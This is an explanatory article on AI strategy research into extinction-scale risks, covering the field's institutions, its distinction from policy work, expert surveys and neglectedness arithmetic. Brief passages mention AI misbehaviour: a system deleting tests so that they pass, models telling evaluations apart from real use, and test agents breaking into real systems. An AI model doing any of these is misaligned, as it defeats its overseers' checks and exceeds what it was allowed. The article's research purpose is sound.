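# AI Strategy Research on Very Large Risks, and Its Most Neglected Questions

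## The risks in question and the people who study them

AI strategy research is high-level research on how best to achieve broad goals concerning artificial intelligence. Researchers who focus on the largest risks aim to reduce the chance of human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, a tyranny that nobody can end, or suffering on an unprecedented scale. They might ask whether slower AI progress would help, or whether one leading AI project would be safer than five competing ones. The field overlaps heavily with macrostrategy, the wider study of which broad issues and aims matter most for the long-run future.

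### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The term comes from the funder Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by its co-founder Karnofsky (2016), also gives a more concrete definition, under which AI would qualify if it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. Transformative AI need not resemble a human mind. A system that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could also qualify if it sped up technological progress enough.

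People tend to take "transformative AI" to mean a change smaller than the industrial revolution. To correct this, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or either world war. Usage still varies, and *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers mean only a change on the scale of electricity.

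*Superintelligence* is a more demanding idea. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. A system would meet this definition if it were better than the best virologists at virology, the best generals at planning a war, and the best people at nearly every other kind of mental work, but not if it could only beat every grandmaster at chess.

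An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. AI systems become good enough to do all or most of the work of AI research, and they help build better systems much faster than people could alone. The better systems are then more useful for AI research, and the process repeats. Copying is a large part of the idea, because a company whose system can replace one research engineer could run many copies of it. Estimates of how many copies could run at once range from thousands to hundreds of millions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

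*Alignment* is the problem of making AI agents act as their developers intend. If a programmer asks a system to fix software until it passes its tests, and the system deletes the tests, it is misaligned in a small way. Alignment does not guarantee a good result, as Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, stressed in a post included in its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. A perfectly aligned system that belongs to a would-be dictator does what the dictator wants. Much strategy research concerns problems like this, which would remain even if engineers solved alignment.

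An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The simplest case is an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering far greater than any so far, with or without extinction. For example, if digital minds can suffer, a company might find it profitable to run billions of them in misery, even while human beings are doing very well.

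*Lock-in* is a state in which values, rulers or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Dictators have always depended on soldiers who might refuse an order. A dictator with an automated army and automated surveillance would not need such soldiers, and could pass both systems on to a chosen successor. Lock-in can also preserve bad values that seem decent to the people who hold them, as many respectable views did in 1700.

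### What "very large" means

Suppose a company buys a hiring tool that marks down applicants with foreign names. Thousands of people miss out on jobs they should have had, and most never learn why. This is a serious wrong, and it is possible with today's technology. But journalists can expose it, courts can award damages, and the company can switch the tool off in an afternoon.

Suppose a criminal group uses AI to write and spread malicious software that shuts down every hospital in a country. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances have nowhere to go, and patients die within hours. Very few events in peacetime would be worse. But doctors switch to paper records, engineers rebuild the systems, and neighbouring countries send help. A few years later the country has working hospitals again, probably with better defences. The deaths can't be undone, but the society still runs its own affairs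 and can learn from what happened.

A permanent loss of human control over AI would take away that ability to recover. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If people came to depend on AI systems in the same way, everyone alive and everyone born afterwards would be affected, and nobody could undo the change. "Very large" here refers to both the number of people affected and the impossibility of recovery.

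There is no sharp line between very large risks and smaller ones. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI useful only for powerful cyberattacks could still shift the global balance of power, so a strategy researcher may study attacks on hospitals for what they might lead to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for a group of governments and international bodies, uses a lower threshold. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which include loss of control and cyberattacks such as those on hospitals, but not bias, which the 2025 edition covered.

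Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* makes the classic argument for giving so much weight to the size and permanence of a risk, even when the risk is speculative, like loss of control, and smaller harms, like a biased hiring tool, are certain. Sandberg (2024) summarises the argument in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. If value adds up across everyone who will ever live, the future could hold an immense amount of it. Reaching that future a little sooner would gain some value, but never reaching it would lose vastly more, so lowering the risk comes first. Someone who gives future people less weight, or who doubts that anyone can measurably change the odds, has reason to resist this conclusion. Others accept a weaker version, in which the interests of people now alive are reason enough to avoid extinction.

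### From one Oxford institute to a scattered field

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers at first worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and according to Sandberg, a long-time member, they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

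The last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls for strategic analysis. *Superintelligence 29*, the notes of an online reading group, explains the reasoning. A discovery mostly lets people know something sooner. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy the timing hardly matters, but for AI safety it may matter a great deal. Bostrom therefore wanted work that was urgent, that looked good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and where extra effort would achieve a lot. He thought that building up a base of capable people and donors fit this description, and so did strategic analysis, especially the search for *crucial considerations*, ideas that would greatly change or reverse the judged value of pursuing some goal. Sandberg compares finding one to noticing that you have been holding the map upside down.

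Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, thought this research was premature. In an interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, he compared it to working on overpopulation on Mars. He said dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work on it productively. A member of the reading group made the good point that overpopulation on Mars would be obvious when it came, whereas the moment when safety work becomes possible might pass unnoticed or come too late to help. Ng's timeline now looks weaker than his doubt about how to work on the problem productively. 80,000 Hours concedes in *Macrostrategy research*, its career guide to the field, that the AI systems and politics being studied often do not exist yet, so it is hard to check whether anyone's conclusions are true.

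The book brought in money. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined the institute to start a programme on AI governance, which became its largest team. The next year Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak. But from 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the grant went unspent. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

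Sandberg blames the institute's closure on "gradual suffocation" by faculty bureaucracy. He reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. He admits his history is not unbiased. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* also attributes the closure to decisions by the faculty.

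Oxford had a second centre, the Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good and tried to interest other academics in the subject. They wrote for peer-reviewed journals and disagreed with each other in print. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended giving the far future overriding weight, while their colleague David Thorstad published *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.

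Meanwhile, staff at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wrote long studies to help it decide how much to spend on AI risk. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, and Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative system. In 2023 Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. Carlsmith also examined whether advanced AI would seek power over people. These studies are forecasts more than strategies, but it is difficult to choose a strategy without some view of how soon advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and how dangerous it will be.

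Both studies had sharp critics. The online post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* complains that as late as 2020 Open Philanthropy's thinking centred on a median of 30 more years to human-level AI. It also accuses Carlsmith of reaching a risk of only about 5% through a known fallacy, which is to split an event into many stages, give each a modest probability and multiply them into a number that is too small. Open Philanthropy staff reply that the organisation has no institutional view. The critic remembers its staff presenting the two studies as representative, but that recollection is the only evidence on this point.

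Forethought started in mid-2024, as the Oxford institutes were closing. Its founders are Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They name the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team as their models. They thought AI would most likely take over the bulk of AI research within two to eight years. They study the problems besides misalignment that a fast transition to advanced AI would create (automated armies, new weapons, the rights of digital beings) and how to reach a very good future once catastrophe has been avoided. They planned to stay small and to write for specialists in companies, think tanks and government.

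MacAskill had worked at the Global Priorities Institute and Davidson at Open Philanthropy, and such moves between organizations are typical. The institutions have changed more than the people have, so when two of these groups agree, they may not have reached the view separately.

### The groups at work in 2026

80,000 Hours keeps a list of places where someone might do this research. As of 28 July 2026 it had these entries:

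- Forethought, which the guide describes as the clearest example of an organisation focused on AI macrostrategy
- the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*
- ACS Research, whose staff study gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence without any sudden takeover
- Redwood Research, mainly a technical group working on the control and alignment of AI, with some writing on strategy
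- the Center on Long-Term Risk, under an agenda of "strategic readiness"
- Macroscopic Ventures, which does research and makes grants on concentrated power and worst-case futures
- Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, both funders with some research of their own
- the Futures Team at the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Hope team at the Foresight Institute
- two teams at Rethink Priorities, one mostly on subjects other than AI, the other a new AI strategy team that had yet to publish anything

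An entry means that 80,000 Hours considered the group a possible employer that summer, but it doesn't prove that the group is producing research. The guide marks the two Oxford institutes as closed, so its editors pay some attention to closures. There is firmer evidence that a few groups are active. The AI Futures Project released an updated forecasting model in December 2025. Forethought said at its launch that it had money only until about March 2026, but it was still on the list in July, and Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report lists Davidson and Rose Hadshar as writers affiliated with Forethought. The guide now lists several well-known figures, including Bostrom and Carlsmith, as independent researchers.

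The risks these groups study have become more pressing in 2026. AI laboratories report that their own systems do a growing share of their research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin, though it could also level off. They also report that agents they were testing have broken into real computer systems. People found out and could step in, so this was far from a permanent loss of control, but it shows that a test can do damage outside the laboratory. Tests are also becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Governments therefore have to choose between acting early on poor evidence, which may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof, which may come only after the harm.

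## How strategy research differs from policy research

Policy researchers study how a particular institution should pursue a goal that people already accept. If a legislature wants AI companies to report serious accidents, a policy researcher can work out who should report, to which agency, and how soon. A strategy researcher asks whether accident reports would do much to prevent a catastrophe, and whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

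### Four levels of work

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson proposed a scheme that makes the difference clearer. They wrote it for Convergence, a new organisation for strategy research on existential risk, so they had an interest in showing that such research was needed. The scheme sorts work by how directly it guides action. *Values research* is about what is worth wanting, and is roughly the same as ethics. *Strategy research* is about how best to achieve a given goal. *Tactics research* is about how to carry out one part of the resulting plan. *Implementation* is everything people then do, from lobbying a minister to hiring more researchers.

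A proposal that the United States and China both limit the size of the AI systems their companies train raises questions at all four levels.

At the level of values, someone has to decide whether human survival is the goal. Most people would say yes without much thought, but someone mainly worried about suffering on a vast scale might choose another goal and judge the limit by that instead.

If the goal is survival, the strategic question is whether slower AI progress would make survival more likely. Slower progress might give engineers time to solve alignment, but it might also give a careless developer time to catch up with a careful one.

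If slower progress does help and both governments want a limit, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. A tactics researcher might ask whether inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, or whether a satellite could spot a hidden data centre from its power lines. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), is also about tactics. It proposes that the two countries set up channels for discussing AI incidents before a crisis, and draws on their experience with an existing agreement about military safety at sea.

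Finally, someone has to write the rule that makes companies report what they train. The rule must specify how large a system has to be before it counts, and whether the company reports before training starts or afterwards. IAPS has also published work close to this level, proposing a common standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, so that one report could serve California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice.

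A mistake at a higher level can spoil good work at a lower one. If slower progress turned out to make survival less likely, a flawless inspection scheme would make things worse by enforcing the limit on progress. Rozendal and colleagues point out that people who skip strategy research still act on an unexamined strategy. Their example is the assumption that when something seems important, you should try to persuade influential people of it.

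Policy research can also change strategy. For example, if inspectors could never find a hidden data centre, a limit might bind only the honest country, and strategists would have to reconsider whether to seek one. When a reader raised this point, Rozendal agreed and said he and his co-authors had described a one-way process only to keep the scheme simple.

Two other kinds of research support every level. *Informing research* gathers facts about the world, such as how many advanced chips China has. *Improvement research* finds better ways to do the other kinds of research, such as a more reliable method of forecasting. Facts are much easier to use once there is a strategy to fit them into. For example, someone who reads about a better method of synthesizing genes, but has no view of how engineered pandemics might start or be stopped, won't know what to do with that information.

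"Policy research" usually means work on the tactical questions and the drafting that follows. Rozendal and colleagues tentatively matched AI policy to their tactics level, but advised against the phrase "AI tactics research" because it sounds military.

### Macrostrategy, cause prioritisation and disentanglement

Rozendal and colleagues define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". "High-level" refers to distance from action, not quality, so it describes even a careless essay on whether to slow down AI but not a brilliant draft of a reporting rule. The definition fits any large goal, so a campaign to end factory farming would need strategy research as well.

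*Macrostrategy* was a term used mostly by the Future of Humanity Institute. Rozendal and colleagues take it to mean the search for crucial considerations about the long-run future, which makes it the broadest part of strategy research. A macrostrategy researcher might ask whether faster economic growth makes the future better or worse. The institute used the term loosely, and also applied it to its paper on the *unilateralist's curse*, the problem that if many people could each publish a dangerous discovery, the one who most underestimates the danger will probably publish it. Rozendal and colleagues thought this idea was useful in planning for several risks but did not think it was a crucial consideration.

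*Cause prioritisation* compares problems with each other. A donor might ask whether the next million dollars should go to preventing pandemics or improving the lives of farm animals. The answer depends heavily on how much a hen's suffering counts, which is a question of values. If the donor has already settled on AI and is choosing between work against misalignment and work against AI-assisted dictatorship, the comparison is much closer to strategy research.

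*Disentanglement research* is work on questions so tangled that nobody yet knows which concepts or methods to use. People could do it in any field. Carrick Flynn, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme, coined the term in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). One such question is how the world should handle an AI arms race. A researcher might begin by separating it into parts, such as whether governments believe they are racing, whether the winner would gain anything lasting, and whether a country that fell behind would take more risks. A historian or an economist could then study each part with ordinary methods.

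Flynn had tried this work himself and failed. He could not say what made some people good at it, though he thought success was easy to recognise afterwards. He also thought very few people could do it, and that this shortage was holding up everyone else.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a good example of how to break a large question into smaller ones. One of its scenarios is a US national project that tries to use advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. The paper's questions about this scenario include what that advantage would consist of and how capable the AI would have to be. Others are whether the project could win through persuasion and propaganda, without an attack, and whether it would be safer to aim for one specific capability than to build superintelligence and decide later how to use it. An expert on propaganda could make progress on the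 persuasion question without taking a view on the whole scenario.

### When a good-sounding goal might do harm

An *intermediate goal* is a nearer aim that people pursue because they think it will improve the final outcome. In global health, a cheaper malaria vaccine is an intermediate goal. People may be unsure how many lives the vaccine would save, but hardly anyone thinks it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

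With AI, it is often uncertain even whether a goal would help or harm. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Rozendal and colleagues quote, that for many important quantities "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". By "sign" he meant whether more of something would be good or bad.

America's lead over China in AI is a good example. Some people think the safest future is one in which a single country is far enough ahead to slow down when it needs to, so they have reason to want a longer lead. People who think peace depends on no country being able to dominate the rest have much less reason to want one. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, an IAPS report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine broad views of how the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI and finds that the value of a larger American lead depends on which view one holds.

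A simple calculation shows why research is valuable when a project could either help or harm. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. On average it lowers the risk by 0.2 points (0.6 minus 0.4), so it looks worth funding. If a study could show beforehand whether the project helps or harms, the funder would go ahead only if it helps, lowering the risk by 0.6 points on average. The study therefore adds 0.4 points, twice what the project was worth without it. Even a study that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would increase the average reduction from 0.2 to 0.4 points.

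The calculation assumes that such a study is possible and that the project can wait for it. If either assumption is false, the study is worth much less.

In a 2017 post, Flynn wrote that uncertainty of this kind should delay most AI policy. He thought nobody knew, for example, whether there should be a national AI laboratory or whether companies should be strictly liable for AI accidents, which means paying even when they are not at fault. He also thought a wrong step would be hard to reverse. People who have just persuaded a legislature to pass a law will struggle to persuade it to pass the opposite one. The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed".

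Rozendal and colleagues also thought that action was riskier than research. A clumsy approach to the wrong official might make a whole government less willing to take existential risk seriously. A strategy paper is further from action, so there is more time to catch its mistakes. But they admitted that strategy research can also do harm. It might give a malicious reader an idea, or waste the time of people who could have done something better. It might also exaggerate how uncertain everything is, so that careful people hold back while careless people go ahead.

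### How far the specialists agree

Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other experienced people in the field. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". People in these discussions disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because new people had joined the field and brought more views.

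The disagreement affected where the money went. Muehlhauser wanted to make grants faster than he could find good ones. If he had known which goals were worth pursuing, he could have paid any competent group to pursue them, whether or not its members cared about existential risk. Instead, much of the money went to research on which goals to choose, to training and career support, and to the few goals he and his colleagues thought clearly good.

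His account summarizes private conversations, and nobody else can check it. But he was well placed to know, and more agreement than he found would have been convenient for him as a funder.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a more systematic attempt. Max Räuker and Michael Aird ran Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). In October and November 2022 they wrote to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 replied. They asked people how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and which other goals they would add. They also asked for each person's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity might manage transformative AI and get good, lasting results. The remaining questions were about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

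The survey's public announcement contains no results. Räuker and Aird put a summary in a shared folder, with rules about passing the information on. Readers first had to request access, but in July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link while keeping the rules. The rules make the survey an awkward source for public argument, though newcomers to the field have used it and two training programmes put it on their reading lists.

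The survey is also old. The team collected the answers just before ChatGPT's release, and Rethink Priorities later warned that readers might notice some odd omissions because events since then had opened up new policy possibilities. A sample of people the organisers already considered knowledgeable will also tend to leave out anyone who thinks the whole field is misguided.

Specialists agree much more about what AI companies should do day to day. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. A majority agreed with each practice except one.

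This result is compatible with Muehlhauser's. Someone who wants a long pause in AI development and someone who wants America to win the race can both want a company to test its models for dangerous abilities. Delaney and colleagues likewise found that better cybersecurity at AI companies looked desirable under almost all of the nine views they considered. People can also agree more easily that a company should do something than on which of 53 goals deserves the next grant.

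The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) more recently surveyed a wider sample of 350 experts on the future of AI, but its results are less relevant to the choice of goals. The experts' main worries included disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding, and *regulatory capture*, in which companies gain power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them. A survey of worries can't settle whether pursuing a given goal would reduce these problems or make them worse. Two experts might both fear regulatory capture, but one might want a powerful new AI agency while the other thinks the companies would soon control it.

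*Components of strategic clarity* (2022), part of a series of posts on the field, distinguishes three things. People have *strategic clarity* if they have a well-grounded plan, *strategic consensus* if they all share the same plan, and *strategic coherence* if their plans don't undermine each other. A field could do well with several clear plans and no consensus. But if one group persuades a government to slow down AI while another helps a favoured company to speed up, both may spend a lot of money and achieve nothing.

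### What changes when the risk is very large

Much of this applies to any ambitious project. A city that wants less traffic, for example, has to choose between broad aims before it designs a bus lane. But very large risks make strategy research harder in several ways and change what counts as a good policy.

A researcher who studies speed limits can compare the number of deaths before and after a change, or compare one region with another. Strategy researchers cannot do this for superintelligence, because there are no past cases of its development under different rules. Some parts of the problem have precedents, such as the control of nuclear weapons, but these differ from AI in ways that might matter a great deal, such as AI's potential to design better AI.

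Feedback is also poor. A company with a bad strategy loses money and usually finds out within a few years. Rozendal and colleagues note that organisations working on existential risk have no measure like profit to help them correct their strategy. If no catastrophe has happened, their work may have succeeded, the danger may never have been real, or the catastrophe may not have arrived yet. If a permanent catastrophe does happen, nobody will be able to use the lesson.

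Researchers also need to judge policies by their effects in the worst cases. If 19 of 20 AI companies joined a voluntary reporting scheme, it would be a great success by most standards. But the company that refused may well be the one most likely to cause a disaster, and then the scheme would do little about the largest risk. A researcher who cares about the total number of accidents might still praise the scheme, while one who cares about extinction would want to know about the company that refused.

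Dafoe (2019) quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on his 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi about how to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's attitude is sensible for a scientist deciding what to believe, but Szilard's is better for deciding how to prepare, provided the precautions don't require too many resources or create too much danger themselves.

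### The case from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning

The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on the largest risks and opportunities. It says that this focus doesn't require *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. According to the agenda, standard cost-benefit reasoning might justify the focus, and many other moral views also give reasons for it.

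In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on one prominent longtermist argument, because it implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism.

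The economist Charles Jones does a calculation of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value that US government agencies place on preventing one death, around $10 million. Such figures come from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones then builds a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight on future generations.

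For comparison, Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s catastrophic risk?*, estimates that the response to Covid in effect cost 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3%. He adds that the simple calculation is incomplete without knowing how well the spending works. The figure of 5% assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify about half a percent of GDP. If the money went to a goal that made things worse, no amount would be justified. So cost-benefit reasoning can show that a government should be willing to spend a great deal, but strategy research is still needed to find something worth funding.

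The argument is strongest for a disaster that would kill the people whose money is being spent. It is weaker for a tyranny that would begin mildly and last for ten thousand years, because most of the victims are not yet alive. It barely applies to the suffering of digital minds, who have no money to offer. People who worry most about the last two outcomes still need some moral argument about future people or other kinds of mind.

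### Hard cases

Suppose a draft law requires a safety report on every AI model that a company trains with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Choosing that threshold is partly policy work, because someone has to decide whether later adjustments to the model count towards the total, and whether a company could escape the law by training several smaller models.

But the threshold also depends on the strategic assumption that larger training runs produce more dangerous systems. If the main danger came from running millions of copies of a modest system, the law would regulate the wrong thing. The threshold might also encourage companies to get the same abilities from less computation. That could make dangerous systems cheaper to build and harder to find, and the law might then do more harm than good.

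The same person may do both policy and strategy research, but one way to classify a piece of research is by what its results could change. It is policy research if new evidence would move the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, and at least partly strategy research if the evidence could persuade the researcher to give up on thresholds and do something else.

Some strategic questions look technical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks what level of AI capability a country would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether the power to destroy other countries' nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough. An engineer might do most of the work on that question, but the answer matters for strategy because a plan to achieve safety through dominance would fail if the required AI were too capable for anyone to control.

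Knowing where a researcher works doesn't help much in classifying the research either. IAPS has published the comparison of nine broad views, the proposal for talks with China and the common reporting standard, which all differ in how close they are to action.

### Doubts about the distinction

Cases like these have led people to doubt that the distinction is worth making. Rozendal and colleagues accept that the boundary between strategy and tactics is gradual, and other writers divide the field differently. Dafoe splits it into the technical landscape, politics, ideal governance and policy. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, splits it into problems, options and proposals. If there were a natural boundary, these writers would probably have drawn it in the same place.

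The distinction between strategy and policy research is blurry, but it can still prevent confusion. Suppose two officials argue for months about the wording of a reporting rule, and one of them privately thinks that any rule that slows American companies will help China and make the world more dangerous. No new wording will satisfy her, because her objection is strategic, so they would save time by discussing that objection first.

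A more serious worry is that strategy researchers know too little about the institutions they write about. A strategist might build a plan around the US government taking over a leading AI company in an emergency, without knowing which law would allow it or whether any agency has staff who could run a data centre. Muehlhauser advises most people who want to do this research to work first in a government or a leading AI laboratory, ideally both.

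A commenter named Max raised a related doubt in reply to Rozendal and colleagues. He thought many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that abstract research had already found nearly all of those it could reliably identify. Kristoffersson agreed that useful strategy research needs some data, but thought a lot could be done with a fairly small amount. Max replied that Rozendal and colleagues could prove him wrong by producing valuable work within a few years.

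Muehlhauser's 2021 post is some evidence for Max's side. He wrote that several people, including himself, had tried to produce more strategic clarity, and that it was not clear they had succeeded. The work he had found most informative since 2015 was mostly forecasts of AI progress and economic growth, and studies of how the world makes and trades computer chips. Most of this is informing research in Rozendal and colleagues' scheme. Strategy seems to have gained more from facts about the world than from pure reflection. This is a reason to base strategy research closely on evidence, though somebody still has to work out what the evidence implies.

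The last doubt is that people already know enough and should act now. Rozendal and colleagues said there might already be enough strategic knowledge but too few people able and willing to use it, in which case money would be better spent on lobbying. They also accepted that the sooner a dangerous event is likely to happen, the better it is to act on a best guess. In 2019 they were unsure when advanced AI would arrive and did not want to act as if it were close.

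That position is harder to hold in 2026, because AI is advancing much faster. Lawmakers also haven't waited for strategists to agree. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has its code of practice. When nearly every strategy recommends a measure, such as better cybersecurity, there is little reason to delay it for more research.

But specialists do not agree in this way about the pace of AI progress or the size of America's lead. Governments and companies are spending enormous sums to speed up AI and stay ahead of each other, and specialists have not settled whether this makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Carrying out these efforts more effectively is therefore an improvement only if they are aimed in the right direction.

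## What it means for a question to be neglected

If specialists can't agree on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely, having more people study the question would help. But the field has hundreds of open questions and few researchers, so funders need a way to tell where one more person would achieve the most. *Neglectedness* is how little work a problem or question receives relative to what it could use. Many people in the field treat neglect as a sign of opportunity, mainly because of a simple arithmetic argument.

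### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, explains this framework and its traps in *ITN 201* (2025). Importance is how valuable it would be to make some amount of progress on a problem. Tractability is how much progress people would make if they put in proportionally more resources. Neglectedness is how much one added unit of resources would increase the total in relative terms. If the unit is one researcher, the good done by adding one is the product of three factors:

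(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per 1% more researchers) × (percent by which one researcher increases the total)

Suppose that completely solving a problem would save 100,000 lives, so that each 1% solved saves 1,000. Suppose also that 1% more researchers would solve another 0.1% of it. If 20 people work on the problem, one more increases the total by 5% and saves 1,000 × 0.1 × 5, or 500 lives. If 1,000 people work on it, one more increases the total by only 0.1% and saves 10 lives, one-fiftieth as many.

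This calculation assumes that the middle factor is the same in both fields, which is true if returns are logarithmic. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the workforce solves the same additional share of the problem. Going from 20 people to 40 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, though the second doubling takes 50 times as many recruits. If progress is *k* ln *N*, where *N* is the number of people and *k* is a constant, one more person adds approximately *k*/*N*. One reader used this rule, and described it as a common assumption, in the discussion of *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), an essay by Vaintrob and others on which AI questions can wait.

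The usual reason for expecting diminishing returns is that people do the easiest useful work first. By the time a thousandth researcher starts on a problem, others have written the obvious papers, so the newcomer has to find something they missed.

Tractability could in principle cancel out the advantage of a small field. If each 1% increase in effort achieved only a fiftieth as much in the field of 20, the newcomer would do equally well in either. Vaintrob recounts an argument that such large differences are unusual. If a problem is ten times less tractable than normal, effort must double ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling would make on a normal problem. But a thousandfold increase would usually solve most of a problem, so even a problem ten times less tractable than normal is exceptional. People who accept this argument often assume that tractability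 varies by no more than a factor of 100. The number of people working on a problem can vary by much more than that, so many comparisons between problems depend mainly on neglectedness.

### When the first researchers achieve little

Rozendal and colleagues expect progress in a research field to be slow at first, then fast, then slow again, following an S-shaped curve. They think it starts slowly because early researchers may not yet know what they want to achieve, which makes much of their work irrelevant, and because the questions need disentangling before anyone can answer them.

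Progress speeds up once a field has some structure, because researchers can tell in advance which projects are pointless, and each successful study gives them ideas for several more. Progress slows again when they have answered the big questions or found them intractable. At that point an extra researcher would do more good working on more practical questions, for instance on tactics rather than strategy.

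An example with invented numbers shows where this model differs from the logarithmic one. Suppose the share of a problem that *N* people can solve is *N*² / (*N*² + 200²). Then 20 people solve 1% of the problem, 200 people solve half, and 1,000 people solve 96%. The table gives the value of adding a little labour to fields of different sizes, scaled so that the value for a field of 1,000 people is 1.

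| People already at work | Logarithmic returns | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 3 |
| 20 | 50 | 13 |
| 200 | 5 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Under both models, a newcomer adds more to a field of 20 people than to a field of 1,000. With logarithmic returns, a newcomer also adds ten times as much to a field of 20 as to a field of 200, but on the S-curve a newcomer adds about two and a half times as much to the field of 200. For a field of five people, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 60.

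A lot of AI strategy research is in the range where the models disagree. Carrick Flynn's failed attempts to disentangle such questions fit the S-curve, on which early progress is slow. But the number of people working on a question isn't enough to place it on the curve. What recent studies led to is more informative. The field is probably past the slow start if each study left two or three questions that an economist or an engineer could take up, and probably still in it if each began by redefining all the terms.

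The table also leaves out some of what early researchers contribute. If one person's map of a confused subject saves each of the next 180 researchers a month, it saves 15 years of work in total. That benefit depends on the later researchers arriving. Pioneering work on a question that nobody else will take up may be worth as little as the S-curve suggests. Rozendal and colleagues thought somebody had to get through the slow start, and they urged donors to fund new strategy organisations even though many of the projects would fail.

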